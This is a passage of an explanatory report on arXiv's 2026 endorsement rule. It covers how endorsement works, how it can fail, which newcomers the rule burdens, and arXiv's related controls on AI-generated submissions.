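Earlier authorship is harder to get than an institutional email address because another person has to agree to it. Someone named on a colleague's arXiv paper had at least one already endorsed coauthor who was willing to publish with them. But arXiv may have endorsed that colleague under the old email check. Suppose two friends with alumni accounts wrote a worthless paper together in 2025 and one of them submitted it. If moderators let it through, the other could claim it as a coauthor and, with the alumni address, might now qualify automatically. The automatic route therefore carries over some of the old check's mistakes.

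The invented example can also show the effect of the extra condition. In the later period, 450 sound and 300 unsound papers came with an institutional email. Suppose that 40% of the sound papers and 5% of the unsound ones were submitted by someone with a claimed paper in the domain. Then 195 papers would still qualify automatically, 180 of them sound and 15 unsound, so the chance that such a paper is sound would rise from 60% to 92%. But the other 270 sound papers, which would once have qualified automatically, would now need an endorser, so the condition would also stop many competent people who are new to publishing.

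arXiv stopped short of Singh's idea that a human endorser should vouch for the reasoning in every first submission. It kept an automatic route, and it does not expect endorsers to verify that the work is correct.

Singh also expected chatbots to change their advice once arXiv changed its rules, because LLMs largely repeat the public guidance in their training data. A chatbot can explain the new rule as easily as the old one, but the user then needs the agreement of a co-author or an endorser, who can refuse. Under the old rule, a user could register on their own in a few minutes with an email address they already had.

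### How to request a personal endorsement

To request an endorsement, an author starts a new submission and selects a category. arXiv then emails the author a link that they can forward to possible endorsers. arXiv advises asking someone who knows the author personally and knows the subject.

An author without such a contact has to approach strangers. *Math Endorsement* recommends starting with recent arXiv papers that the new manuscript cites. Each paper's abstract page has a link at the bottom labelled "Which of these authors are endorsers?" and shows an email address under "Submission history". That address belongs to whoever submitted the paper, who may not be an endorser, so the newcomer may have to find an endorser's address elsewhere.

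The author then forwards the request and can include the manuscript or a link to a scholarly profile, such as one on ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of endorsers at once or to keep asking the same one. One positive endorsement is enough for the domain, but arXiv can revoke it if the author breaks its policies.

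The paper then goes through moderation. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors "get a closer look".

### Whether past authors need an institutional email

Accounts differ on how the rule treats people who already have papers on arXiv. According to Jones, anyone who has previously posted in the same disciplinary section does not need an endorsement. *Math Endorsement* seems to require more, telling people who have submitted or claimed papers but have no institutional email that they "will need to update" their address to an institutional one. Some of arXiv's general help text still described the old practice in April 2026, three months after the change.

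Most of the conflict disappears when who needs endorsement is separated from how they get it. *Math Endorsement* requires endorsement before a person's first paper on arXiv or in a new category. Someone who has already submitted in the domain is endorsed there and does not have to qualify again, even if their account now uses a private email address. The instruction to switch to an institutional email appears under the conditions for automatic endorsement, so it applies to people who still need endorsement. In practice, these are mainly co-authors who have claimed papers their colleagues submitted. Those without an institutional email need a personal endorsement.

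arXiv applies the same instruction to people who submitted papers themselves, but does not explain why they would lack an endorsement. The instruction may be meant for unusual cases, such as authors whose only papers date from before 2004, when arXiv had no endorsement system. arXiv's instructions do not cancel existing endorsements, and Jones's account supports this reading. So someone who used an alumni address to post a first computer science paper in November 2025 can keep posting in computer science.

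An endorsement is valid for a whole domain, although the word "category" can suggest otherwise. A number theorist endorsed in mathematics should therefore not need another endorser before posting a first paper in topology, even though arXiv lists the two fields as separate categories.

### Four authors under the rule

Before the change, a doctoral student in statistics with a university email address and no papers would normally have received automatic endorsement and could have seen a first paper online the same evening. Now the student needs a personal endorsement. arXiv suggests asking the thesis advisor, or another professor in the department who works in the field and is an active arXiv author. Finding an endorser this way is harder in a department where nobody posts to arXiv.

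The student may not need to request an endorsement if the advisor is a co-author and is already endorsed in statistics, because the advisor can submit the paper. The student can then claim the paper and, with a university email address, qualify automatically before submitting the next one. The rule therefore matters most to students who write alone or with co-authors who are also new to arXiv.

A postdoctoral researcher in quantitative biology might have three arXiv papers and still not qualify for automatic endorsement, because colleagues submitted all of them and the researcher never claimed any. Each arXiv paper has a password, and a co-author who has it can claim the paper immediately. A co-author without it can ask arXiv to register them as an author. After claiming the papers, the researcher qualifies with a current university email address. A researcher who has since moved to a company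 that arXiv does not recognise as a research institution needs a personal endorsement, even with the claimed papers. Opening a second account with an old university address would break two arXiv policies, which allow one account per person and require affiliations to be current.

Suppose a physicist who has submitted a dozen papers on superconductors now wants to post one on machine learning. The earlier papers don't count, because condensed matter and computer science are different domains. Before the rule, a university email address would usually have been enough. Now the physicist is in the same position as the doctoral student, unless they have already co-authored an arXiv paper in computer science. This makes some sense, because skill in one field doesn't guarantee competence in another, and a chatbot can help a physicist sound like a computer scientist.

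The domains vary in size, though, which makes the rule somewhat arbitrary. A condensed matter physicist can move from superconductors to soft materials without a new endorsement, but an accelerator physicist whose beam designs prove useful in cancer treatment needs one to post in medical physics.

For an unaffiliated researcher with no earlier papers, the formal requirement is the same as before. *Open Letter* (2026) is by an independent researcher who challenged this requirement in correspondence with arXiv's support staff in the week before the January extension. The researcher argued that requiring endorsement puts some groups at a structural disadvantage, and suggested that arXiv instead accept unendorsed papers provisionally, or freeze them, while its own reviewers decided. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. By the researcher's account, arXiv did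 not address the substance of the criticism and replied that "we cannot make exceptions".

The January change affected unaffiliated researchers who had already co-authored a paper. Before, their publication record could sometimes help them get an automatic endorsement without an institutional email. Under the new rule, a claimed paper cannot make up for the missing address.

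## What an endorser does, and how personal endorsement can fail

The January rule moved many decisions about newcomers from arXiv's software to researchers with recent papers on arXiv, who do the work unpaid. They gain nothing by endorsing a stranger and can ignore the request with almost no consequence.

### Who can endorse

arXiv's software decides who can endorse by counting papers. According to arXiv's help page *How do I become an endorser?*, an author usually needs between two and five papers in the subject area, depending on the area. Only papers that first appeared on arXiv between three months and five years ago count. They must also be linked to the author's account, so researchers who never claim the papers their colleagues submit may not qualify. Endorsers need an endorsement of their own in the area. arXiv's staff cannot grant the status on request, and eminence, affiliation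 and journal editorships make no difference.

The three-month delay spares new authors from getting requests immediately, and the five-year limit excludes people who have left research. Under these rules, a doctoral student with a few recent co-authored papers may be able to endorse, while a famous professor who last posted six years ago cannot. The paper count measures activity in a field, not how well someone judges other people's work.

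An endorsement may not show that the endorser knows the newcomer's topic. In computer science, an endorser needs three papers in any of the field's categories, according to *Public ML Community Post*, an appeal for an endorser on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under that rule, someone who has written only about databases could endorse a newcomer writing about the safety of language models.

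### From the request to the vote

A newcomer forwards a request email containing a link and a six-character code. The endorser opens the link or types the code into a form, then votes yes or no. An endorser who would rather not take part can do nothing, but arXiv asks those who have decided against the newcomer to vote no, because it keeps a record of negative votes.

Only arXiv's administrators see the vote and any comments. arXiv doesn't tell the newcomer who voted or how, although someone who asked only one person and is still waiting can guess. This privacy lets an endorser turn down a colleague's student without a quarrel, but it also means readers never learn who vouched for a bad paper's author. Sigurðsson's "reputational risk", which kept early authors careful about what they posted, therefore hardly applies to endorsers.

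The code is tied to the newcomer's request, and any qualified endorser who receives it can use it. In February 2026, a month after the rule took effect, Østerbye (2026) forwarded arXiv's email, along with the paper, to a mailing list for the programming language Pharo. Any qualified endorser on the list could have voted on the request.

A newcomer needs only one yes, and arXiv's instructions do not stop them from asking someone else after a refusal. This makes the check weaker than any single endorser's judgement. If each endorser approves a certain kind of paper with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one approval from n requests is

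1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that an endorser approves 5% of unsuitable papers from strangers and 30% of suitable ones. Most suitable papers fail only because the endorser doesn't reply. The table shows a paper's chance of success if arXiv requires one endorsement, as it does now, and if it required two.

| Requests sent | Unsuitable, one needed | Suitable, one needed | Unsuitable, two needed | Suitable, two needed |
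|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% | 2% | 47% |
| 20 | 64% | over 99% | 26% | 99% |

A suitable paper is six times as likely as an unsuitable one to be endorsed if its author asks one person, but only about one and a half times as likely if the author asks 20. Requiring two endorsements would stop many more unsuitable papers, but it would also hurt newcomers who write to only a few people. In practice, endorsers' decisions are not independent, since nearly all of them would refuse an obviously absurd paper. The calculation applies better to fluent papers that some endorsers would see through and others would not.

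arXiv's request that newcomers not email large numbers of endorsers therefore protects more than the endorsers' time. It limits how many chances a bad paper gets. But arXiv sees only the votes, and an endorser who deletes an email leaves no vote, so it may not know how many people a newcomer has asked.

### What the endorser has to check

arXiv asks endorsers either to know the person or to see the paper that the person intends to submit. They don't have to read it in detail or verify that it is correct. They should check that it suits the subject area, and they should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or if the work has no connection with current research. They should endorse only people who are submitting their own work, and keep any manuscript they receive confidential, as a journal's referee would.

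A thesis advisor can therefore endorse a student without reading the manuscript. The endorsement is still informed, because an advisor who has worked with a student for two years knows things about the student's training that no document could show, and an LLM cannot fake that working relationship.

An endorser who has never met the newcomer has only the paper to judge, much as a moderator does. An LLM can supply a field's basic facts and cite its recent literature, so an endorser who only skims the paper may not be able to tell whether the author understands either. The endorser would learn more from a conversation, but arXiv doesn't ask endorsers to have one. Under *Math Endorsement*, newcomers don't have to send the manuscript. If a stranger sends only a profile, the endorser has too little information to meet arXiv's standard, and a careful endorser would have to ask for the paper.

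arXiv can revoke a newcomer's endorsement or suspend someone's ability to endorse, but its endorsement policy does not list the grounds for suspension. Suspension would hardly punish an endorser who no longer wants requests, since anyone can ask arXiv to switch off their endorser status. Authors face a heavier penalty, a year's suspension for submitting a paper with unchecked LLM output, as CERN Courier reported in July 2026.

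### Why endorsers ignore requests

Endorsers' total work need not be large. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (Wang, 2026) analysed first-time submitters between July 2024 and April 2026, and its averages work out to about 1,100 a week, or 58,000 a year. Some of these people would qualify automatically through a claimed paper, while authors moving into a second domain would add to the total. If arXiv had, for illustration, 50,000 active endorsers, each would have to approve little more than one newcomer a year.

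arXiv advises new authors to look for endorsers among the researchers they cite, so well-known researchers get more requests from strangers. Those researchers also have the most reason to opt out. One astronomer who receives many requests has no time to sort through them and turns them all down.

Endorsers who do read a request have much more reason to help an acquaintance than a stranger. Endorsing a colleague's student is a small favour that the colleague may return, whereas endorsing a stranger takes time, earns no credit and may help a crank. White_Wolf, a Physics Forums user who wanted to post on arXiv about general relativity, complained that endorsers did not answer emails. Another user replied that they would not endorse a stranger or even agree to read the paper. That user did not seem to be an endorser, and a forum thread cannot show how common the attitude is, but the incentives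 make it unsurprising.

Wang argues that endorsement therefore selects newcomers by their connections and not by the rigour of their work. Selection by connections is plausible, but Wang counted newcomers and did not measure the quality of their papers, so the study cannot show whether newcomers who find an endorser write better papers than those who don't. Connections and competence also overlap, because people usually learn to do research from other researchers.

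### One endorser's protocol

Some endorsers take requests from strangers seriously. Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has published a protocol for people who want an endorsement from him. He says he receives many requests and that generative AI has increased them, but he gives no numbers. The January rule should bring him more requests.

The protocol has three stages, and a request must pass all of them:

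- **Identity.** The newcomer sends a link to a LinkedIn profile that carries the site's identity verification badge. Monperrus wants to be able to tell a real researcher from a fake account or a bot.
- **The paper.** The newcomer sends a complete draft as a PDF, which Monperrus skims to see whether it is a genuine scientific contribution and appropriate for arXiv. An abstract or a title is not enough.
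- **AI review.** Monperrus runs the draft through an automated AI peer review, which checks its basic soundness, its clarity and its fit with the subject area.

The newcomer names the subject area in the same email, and Monperrus replies with a decision. He describes the AI review as a fast filter for papers that are clearly not ready, not as a replacement for human peer review.

In some ways this is stricter than arXiv's own standard, which requires neither an assessment of soundness nor proof of identity. The identity check makes it harder for one person to send requests under several names, but a verified profile doesn't show whether someone understands the paper they have sent.

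With the AI review, software again makes part of the judgement, but it examines the paper instead of the email address. It may still miss the fluent but empty papers that worry Ginsparg. An author can also run a draft through a similar system and revise it until it passes. Monperrus doesn't report how many papers fail the AI review or how often he disagrees with the result, so we can't tell how well it works.

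AI review also raises a question of confidentiality, because an endorser who uploads a manuscript to an outside company's AI service may be sharing it more widely than a journal would let a referee share it. Monperrus at least tells newcomers about the AI review before they send him anything, and an endorser who used it without saying so would be harder to defend.

### Careless approval and mass requests

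There is good evidence that people ask many potential endorsers at once. Monperrus's account supports this, and newcomers also regularly post their codes on public forums, where any endorser can use them. One post contained an unfilled placeholder for the recipient's research, which suggests that its author wrote it as a template for many recipients. In another, the newcomer told endorsers that confirming would take about 30 seconds.

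A public appeal is less of a nuisance than a bulk email because nobody has to answer it, but it may be a worse filter. The endorsers who respond are the ones most willing to approve a stranger, and some may be willing because they don't look closely. This is a reasonable worry because endorsers risk little, but it isn't yet known whether many of them approve papers carelessly. Votes are private, so arXiv itself would have to compare endorsers' decisions with what later happened to the authors they approved.

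### Paid endorsement

Paper mills sell academic credentials, including ready-made papers and places in author lists. A study of more than 18,000 advertisements from seven mills found a typical price of almost $800 for a ghostwritten paper, according to Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article?* (2026). Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* reports prices from $56 to $5,600 for being named first author. "Anything that could be counted toward a reputation is for sale," said Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University. The mills also sell textbook authorship, patents and national awards.

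An endorsement would be easy to sell. The endorser needs only a code, the vote takes seconds, and no reader would see the seller's name. Yet no sale of an arXiv endorsement seems to have become public. A newcomer can get an endorsement for free by asking enough people, which should keep the price low.

The trade in authorship may matter more for automatic endorsement. Someone with a university email address who bought a place on an arXiv paper could claim the paper and qualify without an endorser. Moderators would already have let the paper through, and arXiv's system would treat the buyer like any other co-author. This, too, is possible but undocumented. The advertised products include first authorship of papers in Scopus, a database that covers mainly journals, and most buyers presumably want a journal paper for promotion.

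### Groups that vouch for one another

An endorsed newcomer can soon endorse others. In a domain that requires two papers, someone who posts both in their first month can endorse others three months later. If every member of a group brought in one more person each quarter, a group that started with one endorser would have 16 in a little over a year. Joint papers would make this easier, because the same paper counts for each co-author who claims it.

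Moderation would slow such a group down, since its members need papers that arXiv has announced. But a group that can get passable papers through moderation would no longer need outsiders. Each endorsement would look normal by itself, and it would take the pattern of who had endorsed whom to reveal the group. Only arXiv has the records needed to look for such patterns.

The nearest evidence for endorsement trading concerns citations. Singh described loops of authors citing one another, which require the same kind of cooperation. Anna Abalkina, who researches academic fraud, said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* that people increasingly post preprints to raise citation counts. So some groups have a motive to get their members onto arXiv, but this does not establish that any of them trade endorsements.

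### Endorsed authors who later send poor work

This failure follows from the design, because one endorsement lets an author post across a whole domain and no endorser looks at the later papers. A newcomer could show an endorser a sound paper on algorithms and then post ten AI-generated ones on robotics without the endorser finding out.

Moderation partly makes up for this, but it is lighter for established authors whose earlier papers caused no trouble, as Sigurðsson told CERN Courier. An author who behaves well at first therefore gains moderators' trust as well as permanent or nearly permanent access to the domain. Reyes-Galindo noted in 2016 that arXiv could withdraw endorsement from people who stopped posting in a category, but that would not affect someone who posts too much.

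Zhao and colleagues found that output rose among authors who cited invented references, which suggests that people already on arXiv contribute to the problem. Most of them probably got in through the old email check, so the finding is only weak evidence of how authors with a personal endorsement behave. But it shows why approving someone once is not enough, since an LLM can change how they work a year later.

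arXiv's remedy is revocation, but this applies only to authors who break a policy, and a dull or mistaken paper usually breaks none. Revocation also comes after the paper is public, and arXiv rarely removes public papers.

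## Whom the rule burdens

A sound paper can fail to reach arXiv because its author knows nobody who can endorse them. Such papers are hard to count, and the nearest measure is the number of first-time submitters. Wang found that this number fell by about 13% relative to total submissions after arXiv tightened the rule. With roughly 1,100 first-time submitters a week, that would mean about 150 fewer a week. Moderators would have rejected some of their papers anyway, so the number of sound papers lost must be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

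### Which fields lost newcomers

Wang counted people as new only when they first submitted to arXiv in any subject, and measured them as a share of all submissions in the same category and week. That share would fall if established authors used AI to post more papers, even if just as many newcomers arrived. But the share in computer science dropped by 20% right at 21 January, and a gradual spread of AI tools would not cause a sudden drop on that date.

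The estimates differ greatly between fields:

| Field | Change in newcomers relative to submissions | Average number of co-authors per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative biology | −48.9% | 14.1 |
| Economics | −48.7% | 2.8 |
| Computer science | −21.4% | 13.9 |
| Statistics | −11.5% | 3.8 |
| Mathematics | −6.2% | 2.4 |
| Physics | −6.1% | 89.6 |
| Electrical engineering | −5.1% | 8.6 |

Only the first three changes are statistically distinguishable from zero. The two largest, for biology and economics, are also less certain than they look, because they depend on a few weeks in January. Wang's regression for each field has a separate term for every calendar month, and since the rule was always in force from February onwards, those terms absorb any later change. For biology, at least, the raw counts over a longer period also show a fall, from 3.3 new submitters a day to 1.5.

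According to Wang, newcomers find endorsers through co-authors, so fields with few co-authorship ties suffer most. The table barely supports this. Mathematics has the fewest ties and hardly declined, while quantitative biology has more than any field except physics and declined most. The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. Wang did find a weak link across arXiv's 143 individual categories. The fitted equation implies a fall of about 16% in a field with as few ties as economics and 9% in one with as many as physics, which is far from the gap in the table.

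Another possible reason is that some newcomers can post elsewhere. A biologist can use bioRxiv and an economist can use SSRN without finding an endorser. A mathematician has more reason to keep looking for one, because other mathematicians read arXiv. If this is right, the largest declines occurred where losing access to arXiv harms authors least, and the small decline in mathematics may not reflect the weeks that newcomers spent emailing possible endorsers who never replied.

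Wang suggests that biologists moved from arXiv to bioRxiv, since bioRxiv's submissions rose from 178.2 to 202.1 a day after the rule. That increase is about 13 times the number of newcomers missing from arXiv's biology section, so most of it must have another cause. Wang also did not trace any author from one server to the other. The comparison does show that arXiv's loss was not part of a general slump in biology preprints.

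### Independent and company researchers

The formal requirement did not change in January for people with no affiliation and no earlier papers. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, mindcrime, supported the rule but found it distressing that independent researchers would face a "seemingly" much higher bar. Getting endorsed may still have become harder for them, because doctoral students who once qualified through their email address now write to the same endorsers, and an endorser with time for one request will probably choose the student.

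Endorsers can also add their own requirements. An independent researcher without a verified LinkedIn profile fails Monperrus's first test, however good the paper is.

Endorsers who do look at an outsider's paper may react to its style. Reyes-Galindo asked a scientist interested in unorthodox work about a paper that arXiv had moved to general physics. The scientist did not think the author was a crank, but said that one of the diagrams was the sort that makes physicists think "crackpot!" The author worked at a respected institution. An independent researcher who drew the same diagram would have no such credential to reassure an endorser.

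arXiv's reply to complaints of this kind is that endorsement is not peer review. This helps outsiders in one way, because an endorser does not have to agree with a paper or check its results. But it also means that an endorser owes the newcomer no reasons. An author can appeal if moderators decline a paper, whereas a newcomer whose emails go unanswered has no decision to appeal against.

How much the rule burdens company researchers depends on where they work. At a large AI laboratory, many colleagues will have enough recent papers to endorse a new hire. The only scientist at a small medical device company has to ask outsiders, and may not be free to show them an unpublished manuscript before the company has applied for a patent. arXiv asks endorsers to keep manuscripts confidential, but the company's lawyers may want stronger protection.

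### Students and people changing field

*Math Endorsement* tells students to seek endorsement from an advisor who posts on arXiv, but in economics or biology an advisor may have published for decades without posting there. That advisor also counts as a newcomer, so he or she cannot endorse the student and needs an endorsement to submit their joint paper.

A professor and student who are both new to arXiv need only one outside endorsement between them. Once the professor has it, they can submit joint papers, and each student who claims authorship of one can then qualify automatically with a university email address. A student who writes alone has to find an endorser elsewhere or wait until the professor can endorse them, which requires enough arXiv papers that are at least three months old. The burden is therefore heaviest for the first member of a research group to use arXiv and for students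 who work independently of their advisors.

Wang's figures exclude researchers who change field if they have posted on arXiv before, so nobody has measured the rule's effect on them. viXra One, an index of papers on the rival server viXra, raises the old complaint that endorsement can make it "prohibitively hard" for authors to submit outside their own field. Researchers who change field have some advantages over other newcomers, since their earlier papers show an endorser that they can do research, and they often have colleagues who know someone in the new field.

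arXiv also has a reason to check these authors. Morrisett told Jones that it increasingly hears from well-meaning people who believe they have "stumbled upon something great". Some have no university affiliation, and others work far outside their own field. A physicist entering biology may bring a useful method or repeat a mistake that biologists corrected long ago. An endorser in biology can judge which it is better than arXiv can from an email address.

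### Countries and institutions with few arXiv authors

Astrophysics has the most detailed figures on where arXiv's authors work. *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025* (Lewis, Shah and Alfred, 2026) collected the affiliations on the 18,660 astrophysics papers that arXiv posted in 2025. Authors worked in 129 countries and regions, with 26% of authors in the United States and 11% in China. First authors came from only 105 countries and regions, so at least 24 had authors but no first author.

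Some countries appear mainly because of very large collaborations. When Lewis and colleagues checked why Burkina Faso scored so high on international collaboration, they found an author there on several papers with huge author lists, including one from LIGO, a gravitational wave observatory. arXiv counts a paper for every co-author who claims it, so a researcher with several LIGO papers might qualify as an endorser and could then help other newcomers in the country. But astrophysics is unusually collaborative, with an average of ten authors per paper, and that researcher could endorse only in the same subject area. An economist at the same university would still have to write to strangers abroad.

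The rule's effect on different institutions is less clear. *Submissions by Institution*, arXiv's ranking of universities and other research organisations, includes only those that average at least five papers a year, so it leaves out many of the places where a newcomer is least likely to find an endorser among their colleagues.

In May 2026 Morrisett, who was then responsible for arXiv at Cornell, told Jones that there had been "a handful of complaints" but that the community seemed to have accepted the rule. This is useful evidence about existing users, but much weaker evidence about people who could not get in. Morrisett acknowledged in the same interview that arXiv lacked the tools to say much about its users. He also said that people had always accused arXiv of being "very western, American centric".

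A student in a country with few arXiv authors may well post elsewhere instead of complaining. arXiv could measure the rule's burden better by counting newcomers who started a submission, asked for an endorsement and never got one. The request process begins with an unfinished submission, so arXiv should have the records. A breakdown by country and field would show whether the rule burdens some countries or fields more than others.

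### Older complaints and the founding of viXra

Critics objected to endorsement soon after arXiv introduced it in 2004. One, a retired researcher, did so in 2005 at the end of a physics paper, *Comment on Phys. Rev. D 60 084017 "Classical self-force" by F. Rohrlich*. The researcher had posted before the system began and so did not need an endorser, but wrote that finding one "might not be easy, and I might not want to try". The researcher also predicted that a system meant to stop crackpots would keep out useful work. Authors who decide not to seek an endorser are unlikely to show up in arXiv's count of complaints.

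In a letter to Physics Today, *New Einsteins need positive environment, independent spirit*, Dolan (2006) complained that an independent researcher unknown to any endorser was "simply locked out". Dolan added that endorsers could lose their status by endorsing people whose ideas were too unfamiliar, and argued that arXiv had become no more accessible than a mainstream journal for an outsider with new ideas.

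In July 2009 Gibbs acted on the complaint by starting a rival server, viXra (arXiv spelled backwards). The founding statement, *viXra.org* (2009), said that its founders could not submit to arXiv because of endorsement and moderation. viXra would not check authors' credentials or whether their papers were correct. Gibbs told Physics World (2009) that the server was partly an experiment to see what arXiv was keeping out. Not all the complaints were about endorsement. Marni Sheppeard, a theorist at Oxford, told the magazine that arXiv had barred a serious paper of hers even though she had a suitable endorser.

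Ginsparg replied that arXiv's filters served people within the research community and not "outsiders". He said many professional researchers thought the site already had too much "garbage", while outsiders thought it had too little. His answer leaves open what should happen to an outsider whose work would interest the community.

viXra also tests arXiv's argument that other outlets remain open. arXiv tells people who cannot get an endorsement that they are free to post papers on their own websites or submit them to journals, and Morrisett told Jones that there was "plenty of room" among the world's other repositories. An outsider can certainly make a paper public. But viXra accepted everyone, and professional physicists mostly ignored it, so a physicist who posts there gets a public copy without the readers. For a biologist, bioRxiv offers both.

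The same history shows why arXiv cannot simply drop its checks. Outsiders want to be on arXiv because researchers read it, and researchers read it partly because they trust the papers it accepts. If arXiv accepted everything, posting there would help outsiders less too.

### The open letter and the provisional route

The independent researcher behind *Open Letter* first wrote to arXiv's support staff on 11 January 2026, and they exchanged five messages over six days. In April the researcher published the exchange on Zenodo, a public research repository.

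The central complaint is disparate impact, the term in US discrimination law for a rule that applies to everyone in the same way but harms one group more. The researcher asked arXiv for a disability accommodation and posed six questions about how it governed endorsement. By the researcher's account, arXiv answered the accommodation request with "we cannot make exceptions", said it had no list of endorsers beyond what its website offered, and closed the ticket.

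In the letter, the researcher argues that arXiv had a legal duty to discuss an accommodation. The researcher cites Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, a US law against disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, and points out that Cornell, which then ran arXiv, receives federal money. Both the account of the dispute and the legal argument are the researcher's own. arXiv has since left Cornell, so anyone making the argument now would have to show that the law also covers the new nonprofit.

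Researchers usually meet possible endorsers at conferences, in departments and through colleagues. Regardless of the law, someone whose disability makes it hard to travel or approach strangers has fewer chances to meet them, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

The researcher proposes a provisional route in which arXiv's own reviewers would decide on unendorsed papers. Newcomers would then get a decision from arXiv instead of no reply from strangers they ask for endorsement.

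The main objection to a provisional route is the time it would take. Boboris reports that the submissions of September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five papers. The extra work would depend on how closely someone reads each paper. If 500 people a week used the route and arXiv had 200 moderators, each moderator would spend an extra two and a half minutes a week at one minute per paper, or an hour and a quarter at half an hour per paper.

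A one-minute check is feasible, but fluent AI-written papers often pass a quick look. A half-hour check would catch more of them, but that is a lot to ask of volunteers, and an open route would probably attract far more than 500 people. It looks more practical to reserve the route for people with a specific obstacle, such as a disability or a field in which very few people in their country post. The researcher's request for an accommodation was closer to this than to a general exemption, and limited moderator time is a weak reason for refusing to consider it.

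### Outsiders whose AI-assisted work is correct

Endorsement made sense partly because outsiders who claimed to have solved a famous problem were nearly always wrong. AI has weakened that assumption. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

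Alpöge is a professional mathematician, so this case does not show that amateurs can now prove famous conjectures. But an AI model that can find a correct proof with an expert's guidance may sometimes find a smaller one for somebody with little training. Lean would check that proof the same way no matter who submitted it.

A check on authors cannot separate sound papers from unsound ones. Suppose 1,000 outsiders each have an AI-assisted paper, and 100 of the papers are sound. One in five outsiders, whether or not their paper is sound, knows an endorser who will vouch for them without reading it closely. Then 20 sound papers and 180 unsound ones get through. arXiv has 80% fewer of these papers to moderate, but only 10% are sound, the same proportion as before, and 80 sound papers are kept out. The proportion would rise if endorsers read the papers carefully, but arXiv does not ask them to.

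In mathematics, arXiv could accept a computer-checked proof from a newcomer in place of an endorsement. Software such as Lean would check the logic, but someone who knows the field would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. If a definition is subtly wrong, the software may have verified a different and much easier theorem.

A correct proof can also be pointless. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, a newsletter about AI in science, mentions a warning that the next mathematics paper mills will produce correct proofs instead of fraudulent ones. Automatically accepting anything that Lean verifies would let those papers in, so arXiv would still need people to judge whether a theorem is new and interesting. arXiv asks endorsers to do something similar now, but they judge the author rather than the theorem.

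Most other fields have no equivalent of Lean. A computer can check the algebra in an economics paper, but not whether its data came from a real survey. Biology and economics, where Wang found the largest declines, would therefore gain little from such a route.

arXiv's rules on AI do not themselves exclude these authors. Its policy allows them to use AI as a tool in support of their research, as Boboris confirmed in October 2026. Authors have to report any significant use of text-generating AI, following the standards of their subject. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of its contents, however they produced them, and nobody may list an AI tool as an author. The penalty that CERN Courier describes is for unchecked AI output and does not apply to AI use as such.

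Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's recent restrictions, argues that AI-assisted research is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. This describes an experienced researcher well, but it is less true of an amateur who has a correct proof they cannot follow. The amateur chose the question but relied on software to judge the answer. arXiv's policy makes that person responsible for the proof without specifying whether a successful computer check satisfies that responsibility.

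An amateur who writes a proof with an AI tool's help still needs an endorsement, because the tool cannot be an author. arXiv tells endorsers to refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. An endorser who followed that instruction would have to turn the amateur away even after Lean had confirmed the proof.

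## arXiv's other controls: paper types, bans and a monthly cap

arXiv requires endorsement only before an author's first paper in a subject area, so endorsement does not restrict that author's later papers there. Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv introduced four controls that apply to established authors as well as newcomers.

| Control | Date | Who it affects | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
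| Prior peer review | From 31 October 2025 | Authors of computer science reviews and position papers | A journal or conference must accept the paper first |
| English text | From 11 February 2026 | All authors | The full paper must be available in English |
| Suspension | Announced 14 May 2026 | Authors of papers with unchecked LLM output | A year's ban, often followed by a peer-review condition |
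| Submission cap | From 1 October 2026 | All submitters | Two submissions a month, three active at once |

### Reviews and position papers in computer science

A review article summarises other people's research, and a position paper argues for an opinion, such as how governments should regulate AI. Neither needs a new result, so a chatbot can write either without anybody running an experiment. Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted them only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject a paper without it, according to the AI news site The Decoder. arXiv still accepts other research papers before peer review, and the technology news site 404 Media corrected an early version of its story that suggested otherwise.

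The rule covers authors whom endorsement doesn't screen. A professor with a hundred arXiv papers needs no endorser to post a survey of language models written by a chatbot, but now needs referees to approve it. The rule also makes moderators' work easier, because they can check a letter of acceptance quickly, while a good survey and a list of summaries can look the same at first.

The rule also delays good reviews. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that about 7,350 of the computer science reviews of 2025, or three in five, were not LLM-generated. These would have faced the same wait for referees if the rule had applied all year. The wait matters most for timely papers. A survey of a fast-moving field may be out of date when the referees finish, and a position paper on a proposed law may appear after the vote.

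When arXiv announced the rule, Avasthi objected that supporters of open science were "starting to build journals by accident". arXiv's defence is that its volunteers cannot judge surveys. Doing so means reading the whole paper and knowing what it left out, which is a referee's job. That is a good reason to send surveys to referees, but it doesn't make the referees reliable, since many invented references get through peer review.

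The rule also depends on what counts as a review. An author can add a small experiment to a survey and submit it as research, and a moderator then has to decide which it is. Most of the computer science papers that Elazar and Antoniak attributed to LLMs were not reviews.

### Full text in English

arXiv used to accept papers in other languages if they had an English abstract. Since 11 February 2026 it has required the full paper in English, either as the original or as a translation. One reason is that volunteer moderators may not read the author's language, according to Slator, a news site about translation. Only about 1% of submissions were in other languages, as Slashdot, a technology news forum, noted in its summary of a report in *Nature*. With more than 20,000 submissions a month, that still meant over 200 papers that a moderator might have been able to judge only by the abstract. Endorsement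 didn't help, because an endorsed author could write in any language.

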